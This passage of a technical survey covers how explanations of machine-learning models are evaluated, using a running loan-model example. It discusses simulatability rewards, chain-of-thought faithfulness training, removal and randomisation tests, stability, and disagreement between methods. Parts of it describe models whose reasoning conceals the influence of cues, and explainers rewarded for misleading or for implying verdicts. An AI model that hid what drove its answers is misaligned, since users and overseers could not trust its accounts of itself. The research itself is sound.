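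A model can also get a high consistency score by stating an empty rule. Pres and colleagues found that models often drifted towards "be safe", which fits almost any response. A lender could be just as consistent by stating that it lends responsibly. To prevent this, they prompt the model to state what it will refuse, what it will provide and under which conditions. The training data also need to include both requests the model refuses and requests it complies with, because a rule about refusals isn't tested if the model complies with everything.

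### Admitting the influence of a hint

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply a similar reward to a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer. They add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the options. The simulator reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the model would answer without the cue. If the model would have answered A but chose B because of the remark, its reasoning has to show this for the simulator to predict A.

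When the reasoning fails the test, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to pass. Training makes the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely. On four datasets, training raised a combined score for recognising cue-driven answers and avoiding false alarms by 31 to 48 points. On logic problems, the simulator identified 87 percent of the cue-driven answers after training, compared with 12 percent before, and wrongly flagged fewer than 3 percent of the others.

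Much of the gain comes from the rewriting. On general-knowledge questions, training with rewriting reached a score of 78 after two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours to reach that score. Training with rewriting also scored higher on kinds of cue that were absent from training, at 81 against 67.

The training does not make models' explanations reveal every influence on their answers. The score for cues that favour an option rose from 34 to 72, but the score for cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, rose only from 53 to 57. With more varied changes to the question, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the answers improved too, so the training had made the model easier to predict without making its explanations more informative.

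### When the simulator doesn't need the explanation

A simulator may predict correctly from prior knowledge of the task, without using the explanation. Suppose it has to predict the model's decision after one of the approved applicant's three features gets worse. With a little knowledge of lending, it would predict a refusal each time and be right about income and the record. It would be wrong about tenure, which the model ignores, so only that question shows whether the explanation helps.

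In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this problem with simulators of text classifiers. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test inputs, so a simulator that always gave the true label would agree with them 50 percent of the time. On several datasets, simulators that knew only the task and the class names agreed with the classifiers over 70 percent of the time. Feature attributions, written reasons and descriptions of the concepts the classifier used all added little.

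Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents the simulator from solving the task directly. But the explanation that then scored highest simply named the predicted class, which revealed what the labels meant. Like encoding in selectors, this earns a high score by revealing the answer. Explanations made the clearest difference where the classification task was hard, and Poché and colleagues do not conclude that simulators ignore explanations.

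Hase and Potts partly avoid the problem. Of their more varied questions, they keep only those on which the simulator and the model disagree about the right answer, so the simulator would predict wrongly if it relied on its own knowledge. They also compare the simulator's accuracy with and without the reasoning, and it seems that any such reward should require at least this comparison.

An explanation can also make predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to explain their own unexpected behaviour by imitating reports based on experiments. They used supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, but judged the explanations in the same way, by the predictions of five simulators. The trained models' explanations made the weakest simulators more accurate and the strongest less accurate. The explanations were confident and specific about what would change the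 behaviour, but often wrong. The strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone, so wrong explanations could lower their accuracy more. A reward based on a weak simulator could therefore reinforce explanations that mislead a more capable reader.

Training the Qwen models only to predict, yes or no, whether an edit would change their behaviour worked better, bringing them to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8. But in a further test, two small models trained on the same records each predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. There was no sign that a model had special access to its own workings, so its account of itself may deserve no more trust than an outsider's.

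### Written reasons against attributions in words

A simulator can take any text as input, so simulatability can be used to compare written reasons directly with feature attributions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small language models answer questions about encyclopedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. None of these explanations came from a model trained for simulatability.

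| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reason written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

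Plainly stating which sentence mattered was more useful than writing a fluent reason afterwards, even though a lender would most likely send the fluent reason. Rewording an attribution to make it more readable did not help either.

The gains from step-by-step reasoning partly reflect the passage rather than the model. Llama's reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and its predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Roughly three quarters of the gain therefore came from information that was just as useful for predicting a different model.

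### Rewarding better human decisions

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a Qwen model to write explanations, optimizing them for their effect on people's decisions. Participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a short post. The model listed features to look for but was not allowed to give a verdict.

Reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than people can give, so the researchers first built a simulator of human decisions. They collected 21,263 judgments from 2,452 volunteers and trained small networks to predict how people would respond to a given post and explanation. If q is the predicted probability that a person decides correctly, the reward is

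max(1 + log q, −5)

This gives 0.89 when q is 0.9, 0.31 when it is 0.5 and −1.30 when it is 0.1, so it heavily penalises explanations that mislead most people. Training also penalises long explanations and large departures from the original model.

The volunteers had been right 51.3 percent of the time with explanations from untrained models, about as good as guessing. In a randomised experiment with 693 new participants, estimated accuracy was 63.7 percent with the trained explanations. It was only 55.1 percent when the simulator had learned from decisions invented by a language model, so data from real people clearly mattered. It was 51.0 percent when training had favoured explanations an AI judge preferred. No group worked without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the trained explanations are better than none. A language model standing in for the volunteers had been right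 76.4 percent of the time, so participants might have done better by copying its answers.

The reward depends only on the post, the explanation, the true answer and the simulated human decision, so it does not measure whether an explanation is faithful to how any model reached a prediction. Suppose a lender used the same method to help loan officers judge who will repay, and long-tenured borrowers did repay more reliably. Explanations that pointed to tenure would earn high rewards even if the loan model ignored tenure. The officers would make better decisions but believe something false about the model. A faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction could earn a low reward if it persuaded people to agree with the mistake.

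The explainer can also imply a verdict without stating it. One AI-written post in the study described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint to look for neatly balanced contrasts suggests that a machine wrote the post, while a hint to look for informal, emotional words suggests that a person did. Both hints describe the phrase correctly, so an explainer rewarded for correct decisions can learn to give whichever one points to the right answer. People who follow the hint may then decide correctly without learning why.

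## Tests of faithfulness

Explanations can help people decide correctly without describing any model, so faithfulness has to be tested separately. Most established tests are for feature attributions. In these, a researcher changes the model's input, or the model itself, and checks whether the result fits the explanation. Surrogates can also be tested for average fidelity, selectors with EVAL-X and STRIPE-X, and written reasons for simulatability.

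### Removing the features that matter

In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for explanations that name a set of important features. In the notation of Shanklin and colleagues, s is the model's score for the prediction it made, and the measures are

comprehensiveness = s(input) − s(input without the named features)

sufficiency = s(input) − s(input with only the named features)

A good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness, because removing the important features should weaken the prediction, and low on sufficiency, because those features alone should nearly reproduce it.

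The loan applicant with all three features scores 0.8. Setting income to 0 lowers the score to 0.2, so an explanation that names income has a comprehensiveness of 0.6. An explanation that names the record has 0.5, and one that names tenure has 0. Keeping only income leaves a score of 0.3, which gives a sufficiency of 0.5, while keeping only the record gives a sufficiency of 0.6. Income is the better explanation on both measures, since higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

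These drops confirm the Shapley values' ranking of the features, but they differ in size from the Shapley values, which are 0.4 for income and 0.3 for the record. The sizes differ because a Shapley value also counts what a feature adds when other features are absent.

Deletion and insertion curves test a whole ranking. The deletion test removes features one by one, starting with the most important, and records the score after each step. A good ranking makes the score fall early, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from the baseline and restores features in the same order, so a large area is better. For the loan applicant, with each curve's width set to 1:

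| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, record, tenure | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Record, income, tenure | 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Tenure, income, record | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.28 |

The areas under the deletion and insertion curves reflect only the order of the attributions, so attributions of 0.4, 0.3 and 0 get the same areas as 100, 1 and 0. The areas also depend on the baseline. In the original version for images, deletion sets pixels to zero and insertion restores them onto a blurred copy. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) acknowledges that such settings affect the result, and presents an explainer that optimises the two areas directly. As the title suggests, this makes sense for someone who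 accepts the curves as the definition of faithfulness, but the explainer's good scores then can't count as independent evidence that its explanations are faithful.

### Missing information or strange inputs

When part of a model's input is removed, its score can fall because the model has lost information or because the altered input is off-distribution. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separated these effects in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was right 76.68 percent of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and most of the original drop occurred because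 the altered images were off-distribution for the first network.

In the ROAR (remove and retrain) test, the researcher uses the explainer to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10 percent with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The researcher repeats this with larger shares, up to 90 percent, training five networks each time to average out chance. Removing pixels in the order given by a good explainer lowers accuracy faster than removing them in random order.

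Hooker and colleagues showed the effect of retraining on an artificial dataset in which only four of the 16 features carried information. They deliberately ranked those four last, then removed features in ranked order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even as useless features were removed, which made the worst possible ranking look informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

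In ROAR tests on photographs, several then-popular gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking. Explaining 15 noisy copies of an image and then averaging the squares of the explanations, or taking their variance, did much better, but plain averaging did worse than a single explanation. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR persistently favours blurry attributions, so a method's high rank may partly reflect the smoothness of its attributions.

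The more basic problem is that the retrained network is a different model. The rival lender's model, for example, uses only income, in a population where applicants have sufficient income exactly when they have a clean record. If ROAR deletes income, the retrained model learns to use the record and reproduces every decision. Accuracy does not fall, so income looks unimportant, although the original model used nothing else. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant features can hide each other in this way. They test several levels of removal, hoping accuracy will fall sharply once the last of the redundant features is gone. This helps identify which features carry information about the outcome, but a refused applicant needs to know which ones the lender's original model used.

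Without retraining, the result depends more on what replaces the removed words. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested explanations of small language models that return probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, deleting the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest gave a comprehensiveness of 0.658, and deleting randomly ranked words gave 0.195. When a mask symbol replaced the words instead, KernelSHAP's score fell to 0.584 and the random score rose to 0.297. The rise suggests that the symbol itself disturbs the model, so KernelSHAP's score is hard to interpret without the random score for comparison.

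### Predicting the size of a change

Infidelity tests the sizes of attributions as well as their order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a prediction of how much the score will change. For features that are either present or removed, the measure is

infidelity = average of (Σ φᵢ − drop in score)²

The sum covers the attributions φᵢ of the removed features, and the average runs over many removals. A lower score is better. The general version also allows features to shift by any amount and multiplies each attribution by the size of its feature's shift.

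If the test removes one feature at a time for the loan applicant, the single-removal drops of 0.6, 0.5 and 0 have an infidelity of exactly 0, because the test repeats the calculation that produced them. The Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.027. If the test instead removes each of the seven possible sets of features equally often, the infidelity is 0.023 for the Shapley values and 0.046 for the single-removal drops. The drops do worse here because those for income and the record add up to 1.1, but removing both features together lowers the model's output by only 0.7.

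Yeh and colleagues prove that, in general, the choice of what to remove largely determines which explanation scores best. If the test removes one feature at a time, the best explanation assigns each feature the drop in the model's output when that feature alone is removed. If the test draws sets of features with KernelSHAP's weights, Shapley values are best. If it shifts the features only slightly, the model's slopes are best. If it removes every feature at once, any attributions that add up to the total change in output get a perfect score. Sarpong and Commey likewise note that methods designed to add up in this way pass such a test automatically.

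An explainer's similarity to the test is easy to overlook when the two have different names. Explaining a prediction by removing one feature at a time is known as occlusion, leave-one-out or feature ablation. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares feature ablation with LIME and KernelSHAP on 32 datasets. One of its tests, the faithfulness estimate, scores attributions from −1 to 1 by comparing them with the changes in prediction when features are altered. When the results were grouped by model accuracy, average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 for feature ablation, 0.21 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME. Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation did so well because it works much like the test. On a deletion test, the averages for the three methods never differed by more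 than about 0.04.

A less demanding test checks only relationships that any sensible attribution should satisfy. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (June 2026), Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15 percent of the lowest, which left 16 models of California house prices and 27 of wine quality. They then shifted single features by a fixed amount and compared the change in the prediction with the attributions from SHAP and LIME.

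| Check | Houses: SHAP | Houses: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature fails to move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation between attributions and changes | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Ratio of the top two attributions does not match the ratio of changes | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

SHAP's 26 percent failure rate on the wine predictions is worse than it looks, because the check compares only the most important of 11 features with the least important. Spieker and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the wine data's correlated chemical features.

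The sizes of the attributions were less reliable than their order on both datasets. Between 26 and 33 percent of the features marked as irrelevant also shifted the prediction or the explanation by more than the tolerance. But a violation does not always mean the explainer made an error, because Shapley values are shares of a total, not predictions of the effect of a fixed shift.

### Randomising the model

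An explanation of a trained model should change if the model loses what it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by resetting a network's weights to random values, either one layer at a time or cumulatively, and comparing the explanations before and after. A variant compares the original network's explanations with those of a second network trained on shuffled labels.

Guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient by blocking negative signals, was among the methods that failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that such methods had done well on other tests, which makes the failure more worrying.

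The test result may depend on the images, though. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combined several objects in each image and trained the network to classify just one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different result for a network with random weights, so it passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised. Random weights may also make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, so an explanation could change merely because of the noise.

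The test is useful only for rejecting explainers, because an unfaithful one can still pass. Suppose an explainer for the loan model always swaps the figures for income and the record. Giving the model new random coefficients would change the explainer's output, so it would pass even though all its explanations are wrong.

### Data and models with a known answer

Some benchmarks use artificial data or models in which the important features are known in advance, so that explanations can be checked against them. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five explainers on XAI-Bench, one such benchmark. Correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of explainer did. When correlation was high, MAPLE, which fits local linear models using a tree ensemble, beat the methods based on Shapley values. Accuracy fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME,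 and exact methods became infeasible beyond ten features.

When features are correlated, however, knowing the formula is not enough to determine the correct attribution, because Shapley values also depend on how the explainer fills in absent features. Benchmark designers have to treat one convention as correct, and explainers that use another score lower as a result.

A benchmark with planted rules avoids this by testing only whether a method identifies the features that matter. Delaunay instructed language models to label a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt", and kept only the cases where the model followed the instruction. The next table gives the average share of the code words that each method ranked at the top. It includes two versions of KernelSHAP, one that explains the probability p and one that explains the log-odds,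 ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP, probability | KernelSHAP, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two | 71% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Any of three | 64% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Both of two | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Leave-one-out fails when the words are redundant, because deleting "velvet" doesn't change the prediction while "cobalt" is still there. KernelSHAP also tests the model on notes missing both words.

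Even a perfect result doesn't reveal the model's rule, because Shapley values split the credit equally whether the model needs both words or either one. Delaunay could usually distinguish the two by measuring how pairs of words interact. For the rule with three alternatives, this recovered the right structure in 89 percent of cases on the log-odds scale but only 57 percent on the probability scale. When a probability is close to 0 or 1, a large change in the log-odds barely changes it. For example, a fall in the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

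### Whether the tests agree

Delaunay also ran several removal tests on the same explanations, using 100 texts and the smallest of the models. These are the results for the task with pairs of sentences:

| Method | Comprehensiveness, probability (high is good) | Comprehensiveness, log-odds (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Deletion area (low is good) | Insertion area (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
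| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 4.138 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.790 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 4.803 | 0.289 | 0.238 | 0.746 |
| KernelSHAP, probability | 0.658 | 4.709 | 0.260 | 0.197 | 0.774 |
| KernelSHAP, log-odds | 0.664 | 4.927 | 0.287 | 0.196 | 0.740 |
| Random ranking | 0.195 | 1.496 | 0.528 | 0.510 | 0.493 |

Every test distinguishes the four methods from a random ranking, but the best method depends on the test. The log-odds version of KernelSHAP ranks first on comprehensiveness and deletion but last of the four on insertion, while the reverse is true of leave-one-out. Delaunay writes that LIME and both versions of KernelSHAP consistently beat leave-one-out on sufficiency, but in this table only the probability version of KernelSHAP does. Across four models, the log-odds version was significantly better than the probability version when comprehensiveness was measured in log-odds, and no different when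 it was measured in probability.

Leave-one-out did best on another test, which used invented emergency notes. About 55 percent of the words it ranked highest came from the sentences that determined the correct urgency, compared with 48 to 52 percent for the other three methods and 33 percent for a random ranking. Delaunay counts this as a test of plausibility, which seems right because a model can reach the correct answer from other words.

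For image classifiers, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that tests that remove pixels step by step tended to rank explainers similarly to one another, and so did tests that correlate attributions with the model's outputs. A main reason tests disagreed was that occlusion, one of the explainers, works much like one of the tests. Agreement among three similar tests is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and a researcher who reports only those three can unintentionally favour one explainer.

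More data would not remove all of the disagreement. Imagine a lender with the score

0.1 + 0.5·(I or R) + 0.3·T

where the 0.5 applies if income or the record is good. An applicant with all three features scores 0.9. If the explanation names income, removing it changes nothing, because the record still earns the 0.5, and keeping only income leaves 0.6. If the explanation names tenure, removing it costs 0.3, and keeping only tenure leaves 0.4. Comprehensiveness prefers tenure and sufficiency prefers income, and neither has made a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that many such conflicts have this form. "Income" may mean that the approval depended on income or that income was nearly enough for it, and the explanation does not say which.

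### What a good score supports

A good score supports only the claim the test checked, for the model, inputs and baseline used. For example, the comprehensiveness of 0.6 for the approved applicant's income does not apply to someone with a blemished record.

Faithfulness scores from different models are hard to compare. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a classifier of human-rights cases with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. The penalty left accuracy unchanged but worsened the sufficiency of SHAP explanations in all five training runs. A control penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. The explainer was the same throughout, so a lender can't rely on a sufficiency score published for another model.

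A score's formula can also conflict with how the score is interpreted. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) audited models of malnutrition in Madagascar with a score equal to 1 minus the relative change in the prediction after removing the top features. The paper treats a high score as a sign that those features matter, but the score is high when removing them barely changes the prediction. LIME scored 0.984 for a neural network, which means that removing the three features it ranked highest changed the prediction by less than 2 percent on average. The same score makes up half of the paper's overall "Trust Score".

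For another model, removing 3 of the 83 features gave the same score, 0.62, as removing 82. The paper attributes this to an overconfident model, but the result would look the same if the explainers had correctly found the three features that mattered. Removing three random features would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

In credit, the choice of test can change the reasons an applicant receives. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo that selects reasons for refusal by their Shapley values, relative to an approved applicant. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments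 and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove the full 4. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking the reasons by the effect of removing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues find that the regulation does not specify which of the two methods to use. However, they find support for comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because the notice is meant to show where the application fell short. The procedure allows this comparison, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile of every feature.

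## Stability, and disagreement between methods

A lender can give two almost identical applicants quite different reasons for its decisions. The reasons can also change when the lender retrains its model, or when an analyst explains the same decision with Shapley values instead of LIME. Sometimes the reasons differ because the model behaves differently, but sometimes only the explainer's output has changed.

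### Slightly different inputs

To measure how sharply an explanation changes around one input, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, use a local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and the maximum runs over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x (0.1 in the experiments). L is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, so a lower value means a more stable explanation. Categorical features can't change by tiny amounts, so for them the maximum runs over similar cases in the dataset.

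Small changes to an image barely affected the predictions of a network that reads handwritten digits, but they noticeably changed the explanations from all seven methods tested, LIME's most of all. Methods that alter the input were generally less stable than methods that use gradients, even though the search for the worst nearby input made only 40 attempts for LIME and SHAP, compared with 200 for the others. Part of LIME's poor result may be sampling noise, since its weights vary between random seeds for the same image, and the stability formula divides that variation by the very small distance between the images.

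An unstable explanation can still be correct. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a dog in a way people could hardly see. The network's probability for "bull mastiff" fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the map of important pixels looked remarkably different. That map shows the slope of the score with respect to each pixel, which software can calculate exactly. The network's slopes had changed although its prediction had barely changed, so the new map was accurate.

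The loan model has a similar jump. With a baseline of zeros, the approved applicant's Shapley values are 0.4 for income and 0.3 for the record. If the applicant loses the clean record, the values fall to 0.2 and 0. The explanation moves by √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 for one changed feature, and losing the income instead would move it by 0.45. Both jumps are faithful. Shapley values must add up to the score minus the baseline's 0.1, so they have to change when losing the record lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.3. A constant explanation would have an L of 0, the best possible value, but it would be useless.

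Smoothing an explanation makes the same trade-off, but more mildly. With a very wide kernel, LIME gives income 0.4 for both the approved applicant and the one with a blemished record, although the correct values are 0.6 and 0.2. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a general limit for a variant of LIME and for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. For both, L is at most the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ is the width of the noise. More noise guarantees more stability, but the explanation then describes a larger region.

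*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) makes LIME more stable by adding prior knowledge from outside the model, such as explanations of similar cases. In the simplest case, the result is a weighted average of the prior estimate and LIME's own. Zhao and colleagues report better fidelity as well as better consistency, so a good prior clearly helps. But a bad prior would make the explanations just as consistent. Suppose the loan model ignores tenure, but the prior gives it a weight of 0.4. If the prior counts for as much as 300 samples and the new samples count for 100, tenure would get a weight of about 0.3 on every run.

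### The measure decides how stable an explanation looks

For text, even the amount of instability is uncertain. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, changed a few words in short texts without changing the classifier's prediction, and compared LIME's lists of important words before and after. They counted an explanation as unstable if the similarity of the two lists fell to a set threshold. The table gives the share of attempts in which similarity fell to a threshold of 50 percent, first with the ordinary similarity measure and then with one that gives credit for synonyms.

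| Similarity measure | Tweets | Tweets, with synonyms | Symptom reports | Symptom reports, with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same word in the same position (Kendall) | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| Words in common (Jaccard) | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| Distance moved in the ranking (Spearman) | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

Rank-biased overlap compares the first word of each list, then the first two, the first three and so on, with more weight on the early comparisons. Researchers could use this experiment to report either that LIME is almost always unstable or that it hardly ever is. Giving credit for synonyms seems right in most cases, because if a patient's "vomit" becomes "puked" and LIME's list changes accordingly, the reason is still the same.

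Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found a similar problem with tabular data. They used SHAP to explain the same prediction of the same model several times, each time filling in absent features from a different random sample of 100 cases. On data about 45,000 borrowers, the distance between two runs' attribution values almost never exceeded a threshold taken from randomised explanations. Differences in which features ranked in the top three exceeded their own threshold in 10 to 65 percent of comparisons, depending on the model and the sampling method. When several features have nearly equal attribution values, a tiny change can reorder them.

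For one neural network on this data, the top feature differed in 42.9 percent of pairs of runs. A better sampling method lowered this to 32.0 percent. On two smaller datasets, however, the usual top feature stayed first in about 96 to 97 percent of runs. Explanations of confident predictions were not reliably more stable.

Replacing the random sample with the centres of clusters in the data makes repeated runs much more alike. But for a decision tree on the borrower data, the top three then differed from those based on all the training data by more than the threshold in 89 percent of comparisons, against 6 percent for random samples. Hwang and colleagues point out that this is not simply an error, because the clusters define a different baseline. A lender that chose the clusters for their stability would still be changing what the explanation measures without telling anyone.

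### Retrained models

Retraining a model can change the reasons for a decision without changing the decision. For example, if income and the record always coincide, the original loan model and the income-only model agree on every real applicant. But for the approved applicant, the original model gives Shapley values of 0.40 for income and 0.30 for the record, while the income-only model gives 0.70 and 0. Such models belong to the same Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of that set.

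Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, compared Shapley values from equally good models on three datasets for credit and insurance risk. The values were inconsistent, and sometimes a feature counted for an applicant under one model and against the same applicant under another. They worked out that, in linear models, the sign of a feature's Shapley value can flip if the feature's best-fitting coefficient is near zero and the feature varies little. Correlation with another feature widens the range of coefficients that fit almost equally well.

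Models that agree on a prediction can disagree on the reasons for it. Brunet and colleagues trained 200 small networks that differed only in their random seeds and kept the best 3 percent, with accuracies between 93.3 and 93.6 percent. At some inputs, these networks gave nearly the same probability, but their gradients pointed in very different directions.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of different sources of randomness in training. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying the initial weights, the order of the training data, which units were randomly switched off during training (dropout), or all three. They compared the top features of pairs of networks that made the same prediction. On tabular data, varying the initial weights generally produced the least overlap in top features.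 The source of randomness mattered less on images, but those experiments also used a different kind of network, so the reason is unclear.

Having more good models did not reliably mean more disagreement among them. On the tabular data, reordering the training data or changing the dropout usually left more models close to the best accuracy, but those models gave more similar predictions and explanations. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining usually caused more disagreement than the explainer's own sampling on their two small datasets, while sampling caused more on the two large ones, so which matters more seems to depend on the size of the dataset.

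### When two methods disagree

The best-known study of disagreement between methods is *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna, Han and colleagues. They interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explainers. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought attribution values from different methods were not comparable, and instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures, each of which equals 1 for complete agreement.

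The last column of the table gives the values of the measures when they compare two sets of LIME weights for the refused loan applicant with a blemished record. The weights are +0.4 for income and −0.3 for the record with a very wide kernel, and +0.2 and −0.5 with a very narrow one. Tenure gets 0 both times. The first four measures use the top two features, and the last two use all three.

| Measure | What it calculates | Wide against narrow LIME |
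|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both contain in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both contain with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both contain with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

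One study compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on data about criminal defendants and loan applicants, and on news sentences and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The methods agreed more on which features belonged in the top five, but the data had only seven features, so two random lists would share 71 percent of their top five on average. On news sentences, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

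The methods agreed both most and least on photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for the explanations to settle, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain such a large disagreement.

In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7 percent of the time and one of the gradient methods 7.0 percent. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, 32 percent appealed to intuition, and 23 percent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. People who rely on intuition choose the explanation that seems more plausible, which can be the less faithful one.

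The paper also reports that 86 percent of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements at work, but that figure comes from only 14 people. Seven used personal rules, five had no way to resolve disagreements, and two used a measure such as fidelity.

Much of this disagreement arises because the methods calculate different quantities. For the approved applicant, the slope for income is 0.6 and the Shapley value is 0.4, and both are right. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only between methods meant to calculate the same quantity. They suggest checking first that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then that they treat absent features alike, and then how far each result is from a more accurate calculation with more samples. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as real disagreement. *On the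 Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that a single method's results also vary with its settings and baseline, so even one method can fail the second check.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to interactions and dependence between features, and looks for regions where the explanations agree. The loan model has two such regions. For applicants with clean records, the score is 0.2 + 0.6·I, so LIME at any width and Shapley values with a baseline of zero all assign 0.6 to a sufficient income. For the other applicants, they all assign it 0.2. Explaining each region separately removes the disagreement without hiding anything, though a model with many interactions may need very many regions.

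### Averaging and consensus

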